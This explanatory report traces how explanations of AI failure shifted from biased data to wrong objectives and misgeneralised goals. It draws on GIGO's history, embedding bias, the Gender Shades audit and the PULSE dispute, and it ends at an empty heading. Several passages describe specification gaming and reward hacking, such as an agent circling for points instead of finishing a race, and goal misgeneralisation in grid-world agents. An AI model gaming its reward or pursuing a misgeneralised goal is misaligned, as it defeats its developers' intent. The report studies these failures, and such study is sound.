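# How explanations of AI failure moved from bad data to wrong objectives and misgeneralised goals

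## What did "garbage in, garbage out" mean, and how is a model's failure explained?

Researchers usually attribute the failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to one of three causes. The data its developers trained it on may have been wrong or lopsided. The objective, meaning the score that training pushed the system to improve, may have rewarded the wrong thing. Or the data and the objective may both have been sound, but the system still learned a rule that failed in new situations. Other critics focus instead on the institutions that chose the data, set the objective and decided to use the system.

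Explanations of AI failure based on data, objectives and generalisation grew up in partly separate communities, and they did not follow one another in that order. Warnings about badly chosen objectives are older than the literature on biased data, and work from 2025 and 2026 has brought data back into the account. The data explanation has the best-known slogan, "garbage in, garbage out", which programmers shorten to GIGO. The people who first used it were not thinking of training data, and they disagreed about whom it excused.

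### The history of the phrase

The worry about bad input is older than electronic computers. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), the English mathematician Charles Babbage recalled that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked whether his calculating engine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures. Babbage professed not to understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. Yet his plans for a later machine, the Analytical Engine, included a check for one kind of wrong input. When a calculation needed a logarithm, the engine would ring a bell and stop until an attendant fetched the right punched card. It would then subtract the index number on the card from the number the calculation required. If the result was not zero, the card was wrong and a louder bell would ring. The check could not detect an error in the logarithm itself, but Babbage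 assumed there would be none because the engine would have punched the cards.

The phrase appeared in print about a century later. The earliest use in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’*, a page of dated quotations, is from a story in The Hammond Times of Indiana on 10 November 1957 about mathematicians who worked with the US Army's computers. The reporter associated the phrase with debugging, when a programmer checks whether the results meet the original requirements. One of the mathematicians, Specialist William D. Mellin, explained that if someone has "sloppily programmed" a problem, the answer will be just as incorrect, and that the machine cannot correct the mistake because it cannot think for itself. In his explanation, the garbage was mainly bad instructions.

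Nobody knows who coined the phrase. Many books credit George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, but Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* notes that Fuechsel dated his invention to 1958 or 1959, after the Army story, and was unsure he had coined it. Shapiro (2006) noted in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations* that a consultant was using the phrase in a business journal by 1959. On 1 April 1963, several American newspapers carried a report on the tax service's new computer centre that called the phrase an adage of computer men. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that it caught on because it reassured people who feared for their jobs that the new machines were dumb and needed intelligent handlers.

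The phrase could also serve as an excuse. In *Garbage in, garbage out?*, the historian James Sumner (2017) argues that industry sources promoted the principle to present the computer as a neutral tool that did precisely what it was told. In a letter to the Los Angeles Times in December 1961, which Word Histories reprints, W. E. Patton complained that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to "defend their position", when a proper system ought to have controls over input, processing and output. One letter proves little about an industry, but the programmers' glossary known as the Jargon File similarly describes *GIGO* as a usual retort to users who complain that a program did the wrong thing.

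Others drew a different lesson from the phrase. In a July 1961 Los Angeles Times passage reproduced in *GIGO (1961)* (Zimmer, 2005), Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward was quoted as saying that a system is "only as good as the men who operate it", which puts the fault with the operators. The trade magazine C&A put the fault with the computing profession, arguing that because garbage in gives garbage out, professionals have a duty to use common sense about which data they accept.

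By 1969 some commentators worried less about bad input than about people's readiness to believe the output. In a speech that April, US Representative Cornelius Gallagher (1969), in *Technology and Society*, tried to correct the public's idea that GIGO meant "Garbage in, gospel out", a line that the National Library of Medicine's *Promising Future, Complex Past* highlights in its exhibition on AI. Three months later a Washington Post column, *The 'Mysterious' Computer Will Not Abet Witch-Hunts* (1969), also criticised people's faith in printouts. It added that the computer's air of mystery made it a convenient scapegoat for social ills with human causes. Decades before similar arguments about machine learning, the column held that law and political tradition needed attention more than any technology did.

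### How developers train a model

In Mellin's work, a person wrote out the steps before any data went in. In supervised machine learning, developers instead collect examples with known answers, and an automatic procedure works out the rule from them. Bad data fed to Mellin's machine spoiled one answer, whereas bad training data can spoil the rule itself, so the model may later give wrong answers even when its inputs are clean.

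Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) make this extension of the phrase explicit in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* and explain why bad training data is hard to detect. Developers usually test a model on data held back from the same dataset they trained it on, so an error that runs through the whole dataset is also in the test data. Outsiders often cannot inspect the data. An earlier study led by Geiger, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), examined papers that trained models on Twitter data. Of those that reported a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who had labelled it, and 11% released the data.

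The procedure itself is simple to write down. A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Call the parameters $\theta$ and the function $f_\theta$. The dataset holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$: a photograph and the word "cat", say. A loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between the model's output and the desired one into a number, larger for worse answers. Training is a search for the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible:

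$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

An optimiser searches for parameters $\theta$ that score well. In a neural network, it typically starts from random parameters, computes which small change to each one would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this very many times. No one writes down the rule that the $\theta$ it ends at implements.

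The formula shows two possible sources of failure: the dataset, which supplies every $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the loss $\ell$. A third, less obvious source is the "arg min", which suggests a single best $\theta$ when usually a great many do about equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts its analysis from this fact. Two settings of the parameters can both perform well on the training data and still give different answers on later data. Which one the developers get depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

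A toy case shows how this happens. Suppose a factory wants software that estimates a boiler's temperature from two gauges, as $\theta_1 g_1 + \theta_2 g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the readings. In every training record both gauges show the true temperature $t_i$. With squared error as the loss, the total is

$$\sum_i (\theta_1 t_i + \theta_2 t_i - t_i)^2 = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2 \sum_i t_i^2,$$

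which is zero whenever $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. Trusting only the first gauge gives a perfect score. So does trusting only the second, or averaging them. An optimiser that starts at $(0, 0)$ and always steps straight downhill will nudge both parameters by the same amount each time, so it ends at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the average. Then one day the second gauge breaks and reads 0 while the boiler stands at 100 degrees. The software's estimate is 50. Had the optimiser started at $(1, 0)$, it would have stayed there, with the same perfect training score, and the estimate would have been 100.

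The broken gauge is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in later. Without the shift, nobody would have found out which of the perfect rules the software had learned.

### Three frames and a structural explanation

In this report, a *frame* is the habit of attributing failures to a particular part of a system or its setting. Each of the three places in the training procedure has a corresponding frame.

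According to the data explanation, a model fails because its training data are wrong, skewed or unrepresentative. The usual examples are audits that found face-analysis software least accurate on darker-skinned women. If this explanation is right, better data should fix the failure, and a different learning method trained on the same data should fail in much the same way.

The objective frame explains a model's misbehaviour by saying that its developers trained it to maximise the wrong thing. Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable substitute that can increase without producing the result they want. Many of the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted by an optimiser to earn more. One such agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the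 race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally specified without achieving the intended result. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. Under this explanation, a more thorough search for high scores should make the problem worse, because behaviour the designers don't want can earn those scores.

The generalisation frame locates the failure in the "arg min", the choice of a model that minimises the loss. Several rules fit the training equally well, and the model learned one that fails in new situations. For example, an agent trained on a game where the coin was always at the end of the level learned to run to the end, and it ran past the coin once researchers moved it. The typical sign is good behaviour throughout training followed by failure when conditions change. One would also expect that retraining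 with the same data and loss, but a different starting point or learning method, could sometimes produce a model that behaves well.

The structural explanation places the cause of a failure in the institutions and choices behind a system's design, data and use, none of which appear in the formula. Someone chose which examples to collect, settled for a particular loss function, and let the output determine a hiring decision or control a boiler. If those decisions are the cause, the harm will recur in other ways even if engineers repair each model.

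The frames overlap. A label $y_i$ is a piece of data, but developers also use it to specify what they want, so a bad label can count as a fault in the dataset or in the objective. The distinction is even less clear in reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues note that the "dataset" there often consists of the situations, actions and rewards that the system encountered while acting, so the reward is part of the data.

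### The single-change test

One way to compare the explanations is to ask which single change would have prevented the failure. Lawyers similarly ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's act.

For the boiler, at least four changes pass, and each works alone. The factory could have fixed the data by adding one training record from a day when the second gauge was broken, which would have left $(1, 0)$ as the only perfect rule. The developers could have fixed the objective by adding a small penalty to the loss for relying on the second gauge, or fixed the generalisation by starting the optimiser somewhere else. The manager could have made a structural fix by having someone inspect the gauges.

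Real cases are harder to explain, because usually nobody retrains the model to test a suspected cause. Geiger and colleagues discuss a hiring model that Amazon built and then scrapped over gender bias. Its labels recorded whether the company's managers had hired each past applicant. The developers had already tried leaving gender out of the inputs, but the bias remained because other features of the résumés stood in for gender. Geiger and colleagues suggest that new labels from a diverse team of trained recruiters, instructed to focus on non-discrimination, may have produced quite a different classifier, though no retrained model confirms this. Even if they are right, it is unclear whether to blame the data or the objective. The new labels would have been new data, and a company with a better hiring record would not have needed them. But they would also have changed the target from predicting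 whom managers used to hire to predicting whom careful assessors would recommend.

In a simulation, researchers can change how an agent is trained and observe the result. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where an apple earned +1 and a collision with a monster earned −1. Shields gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters partway through, and this agent then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained with the same rewards on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

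So a change in training experience was enough. Shah and colleagues still treat the case as one of generalisation, because the feedback was correct at every step and even the short episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agent sometimes earned a reward for an apple but never for a shield. A defender of the data frame can correctly reply that 25-step episodes were unrepresentative of 200-step ones. The objective frame explains less here, because the obvious fix, a penalty for picking up shields when no monsters remain, would hardly ever have applied in the first 25 steps.

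Several changes can pass the test because failures like these need several conditions at once. The boiler estimate went wrong only because the gauges had always agreed in training, the loss was the same whichever gauge the model relied on, the optimiser started where it did, and nobody caught the broken gauge. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the error. Calling one of them "the cause" is therefore partly a choice, and people make it on grounds outside the formula: which change is cheapest, which would also prevent the next failure, who had the power to make it, and who ought to pay. Hayward and Patton were already making that choice differently in 1961.

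The choice of explanation is only partly free, because some candidate repairs fail the test, as removing gender from Amazon's inputs did. The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose a hiring model has skewed labels and a loss that rewards the wrong quality, and either fault alone would have produced the same bad shortlist. Fixing only one would not prevent the failure, so an investigator who tried the repairs one at a time would wrongly rule out both faults.

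## How did biased data become the usual explanation of AI failure?

An investigator who cannot retrain a model has to infer why it failed. Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers and reporters found several systems that worked badly for women or for people with darker skin, and they often inferred that the training data were to blame. They had some good evidence. In one experiment, researchers almost eliminated a measured gender bias by removing less than 1% of the training text. But people used "biased data" to mean three different faults, and fixing one may not fix another.

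### Three kinds of biased data

Sometimes a sample includes few or no members of a group. Training minimises the total loss over all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. If darker-skinned women appear in 4% of a dataset's photographs, a parameter change that raises the loss by 23 units on each of those photographs and lowers it by one unit on each of the others will still reduce the total, because for every 100 photographs the loss rises by 92 units and falls by 96. A larger model may be able to avoid that trade-off, but it still has few examples from which to learn what those women's faces look like.

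In other datasets every group is well represented, but the labels reflect the prejudice of the people who supplied them. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) describes an experiment on employers that suggests how large the problem is. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the candidates' names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than candidates with African American names.

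Now suppose a developer used decisions like these as labels, and that the employers had invited 15% of one group and 10% of the other. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for a set of identical inputs is the average of their labels. A model that can see the names will therefore score the first group at 0.15 and the second at 0.10. More résumés from the same employers would only make those estimates firmer. (A label can also be free of prejudice and still measure the wrong thing, as when a health-care algorithm used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, but that is closer to a badly chosen objective.)

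The hardest data to repair are accurate records of an unequal world. In 2018 women held fewer than 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, according to Microsoft, so search results for "CEO" that show pictures of men are not factually wrong. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, said that systems trained to mimic the decisions of a biased society "will necessarily reproduce its biases". Checking such data for errors won't help, because they are already accurate. Someone has to decide that the model should depart from the record, and by how much.

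Blaming the data for AI failures implies three predictions. Errors should be most common where examples are scarce. A model that only passes on the prejudice or inequality in its data should not produce output more skewed than the data. And better data should fix the fault, whichever learning method the developers use.

The résumé example already casts doubt on the prediction about skew. If the two groups are equally large and an employer interviews only the top-scoring half, a gap of 0.15 to 0.10 produces a shortlist with nobody from the second group. A defender of the biased-data explanation can answer that the scores were no more skewed than the labels and that the employer's cut-off added the rest of the skew. That is true, but it means the data explain only part of the harm.

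### Stereotypes in word embeddings

Much of the early evidence came from word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, which a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Nobody labels the text, so any associations found in the vectors can't come from prejudiced labellers.

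Researchers already knew that arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried this on a popular embedding built from Google News articles and got the analogy they used as the title. They remarked that one might have hoped for less bias in text written largely by professional journalists. They then used a program to generate 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least five of the ten workers called the pair stereotyped in 29 cases, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and judged the analogy appropriate in 72, such as queen–king.

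The famous homemaker example is partly an artefact. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code never returns a word that was in the question. If man is to doctor as woman is to X, then X cannot be "doctor", even if the embedding is unbiased. When they lifted the restriction, the standard method did return "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". This doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased, because without the restriction the method also tends to repeat a word from the question in ordinary analogies (man is to king as woman is to king), and its accuracy on a standard test fell from 74% to 21%. They concluded that embeddings do contain human biases, but that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

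Caliskan and her co-authors had a better instrument. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how much faster people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words. The researchers replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is larger when the words are more alike. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, they defined

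$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\, \cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\, \cos(w, b).$$

To compare two sets of target words $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects, they took the difference between the average scores and divided it by the standard deviation across all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}.$$

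They applied this to an off-the-shelf embedding computed from about 840 billion words of web text, and it reproduced every human bias they tested. The scores were 1.50 for flowers over insects, 1.41 for the association of European American rather than African American names with pleasant words, and 1.81 for the association of men's names with careers and women's with family. Across 50 occupations, how strongly a job title leaned towards female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in US labour statistics.

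The same text therefore held two kinds of bias. The embedding was largely correct about which people do which jobs, but it also rated one set of names as more pleasant than another, a prejudice in the text that no labour statistic could justify.

A match between a model and its society suggests that the text links them, and changing the text can test this. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, ran such a test on 20 years of New York Times articles. They used the score described above, with science and arts words as targets and male and female words as attributes. Retraining once for every article was impractical, so they derived a formula that approximates how the score would change if a given article were absent. When they removed whole sets of articles and retrained, the formula's predictions proved very accurate.

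Then they removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the collection. They had chosen the articles for their effect on embeddings made with one algorithm, GloVe, but the removal also cut the bias score of embeddings they trained with another, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. The new embeddings solved analogies about as well as the old ones. Across all their experiments, 38 of 40 targeted removals changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random ones.

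This result passes the single-change test about as clearly as a data explanation can, and the fault persisted when the same data were used with another learning method. The score is somewhat fragile, however. It averages over short word lists, and a few articles can shift the vectors of rare words on them, such as "astronomy" and "hers", so a large change in the score may overstate the change in the embedding as a whole. There was also little wrong with the articles, which would have passed a fact-check. Many were obituaries of male scientists or reports of their work, and one listed the new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of them men. Removing such articles to get "better data" made the record less complete.

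Nor does a fault that comes from the data have to be repaired there. Bolukbasi and colleagues left the text alone and edited the vectors. From ten pairs such as she–he they computed a direction $g$ that captured most of the difference between the male and female words. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its vector $w$ that lay along $g$ and rescaled what was left:

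$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\, g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\, g \rVert}.$$

A further step evened up the gendered pairs, so that "nurse" was equally close to "he" and "she". They also warned that software built on embeddings could amplify the stereotypes in text. Brunet and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which image models amplified gender bias, showing more of it than the datasets they had learned from.

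### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence about missing groups came from photographs. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask, as she describes on the lab's *Gender Shades* project page. She then ran her profile picture through several face-analysis demos, two of which found no face and two of which labelled her male.

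To find out whether she was an exception, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial services that label a face as male or female. Microsoft and IBM sold two of them, and the third was Face++, from China. The existing test sets were no use for the purpose, since people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their range of skin tones and their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the lower three types "lighter" and the upper three "darker". They ran the test in April and May 2017, with these results:

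| Faces misclassified (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Such gaps could escape notice because a service's overall error is the average of its errors on the four groups, weighted by their share of the test set. Darker women were 21.3% of the parliamentarians, and Microsoft's overall error was 6.3%. In IJB-A, a US government test set, darker women were 4.4% of the people and lighter men were 59.4%. With that mixture, the same four error rates would average about 2.2%, so the developers could have reported nearly 98% accuracy for a service that failed on one darker woman in five.

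Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether photo quality could explain the errors, since cameras often expose lighter skin better and the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They analysed the South African portraits separately, because these were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker people. The pattern held, and every error that Microsoft's service made on these portraits was on a darker woman.

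It is less certain that a shortage of training data caused the errors. None of the three companies said what data it had used, so the researchers could only infer a shortage from the results and from the make-up of public datasets. A simple shortage of darker faces also doesn't explain the Face++ results well, because it should have led to more errors on darker men too, and the service did as well on them as on lighter men. Its training set may have lacked darker women in particular. Alternatively, the problem may have been the cut-off at which the service turns its internal score into "male" or "female". If darker faces generally scored closer to "male", the service would misclassify many darker women and hardly any darker men. Skewed data could shift the scores that way, but the company chose the cut-off.

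### Did better data cure the fault?

The companies learned of the first audit's results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that errors on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from about 34 to under 4 at Face++, while at IBM it roughly halved, to 16.7. Overall errors also fell, so the improvement had not come from serving other people worse. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker women, respectively, and none of the lighter men.

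The biased-data explanation predicts this. The result also rules out the possibility that the test photographs were too poor to classify, since the same photographs were used before. But the companies had changed more than their data. Microsoft listed an improved classifier as well as larger and revised datasets and a new effort to collect pictures. IBM told the researchers that its new service used "different training data and different recognition capabilities". Isolating the effect of the data would have required training the old classifier on the new pictures and the new classifier on the old ones, and no outsider could do either.

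The companies didn't have the test photographs, but the published paper explained how to assemble them, so a company could also have tuned its service to that kind of portrait. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 17%, because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their poor results in 2018 don't show how fast a company improves without an audit. Better data probably explains much of the improvement, given how large the gains for darker-skinned women were and how much data Microsoft collected. But the follow-up is stronger evidence that the companies could fix the fault once they had a reason to.

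### Amazon's hiring tool

The most quoted example of the biased-data explanation dates from October 2018. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the work, described software that a team in Edinburgh had been building since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

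Something in the training must have tied the word "women's" to a worse score for the software to penalise it consistently. A shortage of women's résumés would, on its own, make the ratings of women unreliable, too high about as often as too low. Geiger and colleagues took the labels to be managers' past hiring decisions, which would make this a case of prejudiced labels or of an accurate record of unequal hiring. Goodman's commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, described a tool that looked for résumés resembling those in its training set and was therefore "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. In that case, the decision to reward resemblance deserves some of the blame. Dastin's report does not establish which account is right.

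Amazon's recruiting software also often recommended unqualified people for all manner of jobs, with almost random results, though retellings rarely mention this. The report's sources gave it as a reason why Amazon closed the project, and they attributed it to problems with the data too. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The episode is weaker evidence for the biased-data explanation than its fame suggests, because nobody outside the company could inspect the models and nobody reported what better data would have done.

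### Why the explanation spread

Almost anyone could follow the argument that a model learns from what people have written and done, and so picks up their prejudices. Caliskan told Popular Science, in *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, that AI trained on human language would "necessarily imbibe these biases". One of her co-authors called the outcome inevitable in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. That was too strong, because Brunet's team later removed most of one such bias by leaving 10,000 articles out of the training data.

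The fault was also easy to measure from outside. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only photographs and an account with each service, not source code or training data. Their main finding fits in a three-row table, a form legislators can use. Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits when she testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Other publications had cited the first audit more than 3,400 times within about five years, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

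The biased-data explanation gave engineers a task, which was to find out who was missing from the data and collect more pictures of them. It also suited their employers, since a company that needs better data can keep selling its product while it gathers them. When Microsoft announced the new version of its facial recognition technology, it wrote that AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". Vice-Admiral Hayward had used nearly the same words in 1961 about the people who operated the system. Two days after the announcement, Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft improves facial recognition tech to better recognize darker skin tones* (2018) attributed the gains to larger training datasets and did not list the improved classifier among the causes.

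Fixing the data created new problems. To make face datasets more diverse, IBM assembled one from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr, without the consent of the people in them. Buolamwini also did not think accuracy was enough. She wrote on the MIT Media Lab page that authoritarian governments could abuse even flawless face analysis, and that citizens should have a say in whether their towns used it at all.

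## Which unfair results can biased data not explain?

The best-known public challenge to the biased-data explanation came in June 2020 and concerned PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Someone on Twitter gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. AI researchers argued for days about whether the training data were at fault. Later experiments suggest that the data were at fault, but that the way the program searched for a face also mattered. Biased data explain less of the unfairness in other cases, such as a health-care algorithm and Facebook's advertising system.

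### The PULSE dispute

PULSE can't restore the detail in a blurred image, because the detail is gone. As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, explain, many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels, and the program looks for one of them. It relies on StyleGAN, a model that NVIDIA researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face $G(z)$. PULSE starts from a random $z$ and adjusts it over 100 steps to reduce the mismatch

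$$\lVert DS(G(z)) - I \rVert,$$

where $I$ is the blurred image and $DS$ shrinks a sharp face to the same size. Nothing in this formula refers to the person in the original photograph. A white face that shrinks to Obama's pixels counts as a complete success.

The day after the Obama picture appeared, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". In tweets collected by the online magazine The Gradient, he blamed StyleGAN's training photographs, which mainly showed white people. He predicted that exactly the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

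Timnit Gebru, co-author of the Gender Shades audit, replied that LeCun could not "just reduce harms to dataset bias" and should listen to people from marginalised communities. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause. He listed five sources of bias: the data, the features designers extract from them, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the system. But he still thought the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data.

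Gebru's objection was structural, so adding four technical causes to the list doesn't fully answer it. Other researchers described what such a list leaves out. Deborah Raji, who had worked on the follow-up to Gender Shades, said in The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) that the failure to test for this situation was astounding and probably reflected who gets to build such systems. Vidushi Marda wrote that the picture was a call to reconsider the institutions and people behind the technology, rather than a call for more diverse datasets.

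The history of PULSE gives this view some support. Menon and colleagues evaluated the program on a collection of celebrity photographs in which almost 90% of the people were white, because it was the accepted benchmark in their field. PULSE found a match every time. They noted afterwards that such a benchmark can let bias go unnoticed. Testing the program on other faces would have revealed the problem before release, whatever its technical cause, though it would not have changed the program's output.

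Several critics did argue about the technical cause. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that even if developers trained on the whole American population, a loss based on average error would make almost everyone look white, while one based on median error might make more people look black. Squared error is smallest at the mean of the possible answers, and absolute error at their median. Suppose ten faces fit a blurred image equally well, and skin brightness is 0.8 in seven of them and 0.2 in three. Minimising squared error gives 0.62, a shade that none of the ten has. Minimising absolute error gives 0.8, the majority's shade. The choice of loss therefore changes the result, but in this example the median is worse for the minority, contrary to El Mhamdi's guess. The point has little bearing on PULSE, because its designers built it to avoid averaging over possible faces, since averages look blurred.

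The artist Mario Klingemann came closer to the mechanism by keeping StyleGAN but running his own search from different random starting points. The Verge reported that he got more non-white faces from the same image of Obama. If StyleGAN could already produce those faces, its training data had not ruled them out. But Menon and colleagues had also tried many random starts and saw no effect, and changing the region in which PULSE searched did not help either. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, and cited an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black. I would not put much weight on either test. Klingemann posted a handful of pictures and warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples, and Menon and colleagues reported no counts for their random starts.

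The team tested PULSE, without retraining it, on FairFace, a dataset with a roughly even mix of races. The team reported success rates from 79.2% for Black faces to 90.2% for Latino faces. But "success" meant only that PULSE found some face that shrank to the right pixels, so a white face generated from a photo of Obama would have counted.

### What happens with different data, or a different search

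A proper test of LeCun's prediction came later. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, trained PULSE and four other methods on FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photographs in seven racial categories. They then trained the same methods on a subset of about 20,000 photographs, more than 80% of them of white people. A classifier judged whether each sharpened face had kept the race of the original:

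| Faces that changed race (%) | White-heavy training set | Balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65 | 59 |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56 | 37 |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adapted for fairness | 46 | 30 |
| Posterior sampling | 33 | 31 |
| DDRM | 68 | 36 |

Every method did better with balanced data, as the biased-data explanation predicts, although the balanced set was also four times as large, which may account for some of the improvement. But the choice of method mattered about as much. A developer who had only the photographs that overrepresented white people could have halved the errors by using posterior sampling instead of DDRM, though the faces would have been rather blurry. Even with balanced data, every method failed a statistical test for equal treatment of the seven groups.

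Training PULSE on balanced data improved it only slightly. The researchers tested it on images so blurred that they contained no information about race. When trained mostly on white faces, it generated almost only white faces. After training on balanced data, it generated no white faces, and the classifier labelled nearly all of its output Southeast Asian or Latino. LeCun was right that new data would change who appeared, but the results were still unbalanced.

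Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain how a program can exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Suppose 80% of the animals in a collection are dogs and 20% are cats, and a blurred image fits cats twice as well as it fits dogs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the animal is a dog is still

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

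A program that aims to be right as often as possible will therefore draw a dog. If no blurred image favours cats by more than two to one, the program will never draw a cat. Posterior sampling instead picks an answer at random in proportion to its probability, so it would draw a cat from this image one time in three.

To test this, they trained a generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then used both methods with it to reconstruct images of 125 cats and 500 dogs that had been shrunk to eight by eight pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and only 10 of the dogs into cats, so about 5% of its output was cats. Posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, so 18% of its output was cats. When they reversed the training proportions, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats, much as LeCun would have expected.

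Both changes pass the single-change test. The data determined which animal was in the minority, while the choice of search affected how much of that minority was lost. Posterior sampling, the fairer search, made 129 errors in all, compared with 111 for PULSE, so a developer who looked only at total accuracy would have chosen PULSE. Jalal and colleagues also found that posterior sampling preserved Obama's features better in the photograph of him, but that test changed the generator as well as the search, so the cat and dog results are clearer evidence.

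Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the general case in a 2021 essay, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. One of her examples is compression, in which engineers delete many of a network's connections, or store its numbers less precisely, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy may hardly change, but the extra errors fall disproportionately on kinds of example that were rare in training. The overall average hides these errors, as it did for the face-analysis services in the Gender Shades audit.

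The group suffered because it was rare in the data, and compression would probably harm it less if the data were balanced. But leaving the model uncompressed would also have prevented the harm. Hooker argued that changing a design can be easier than collecting enough data on everyone a dataset might have missed.

### Amplified stereotypes

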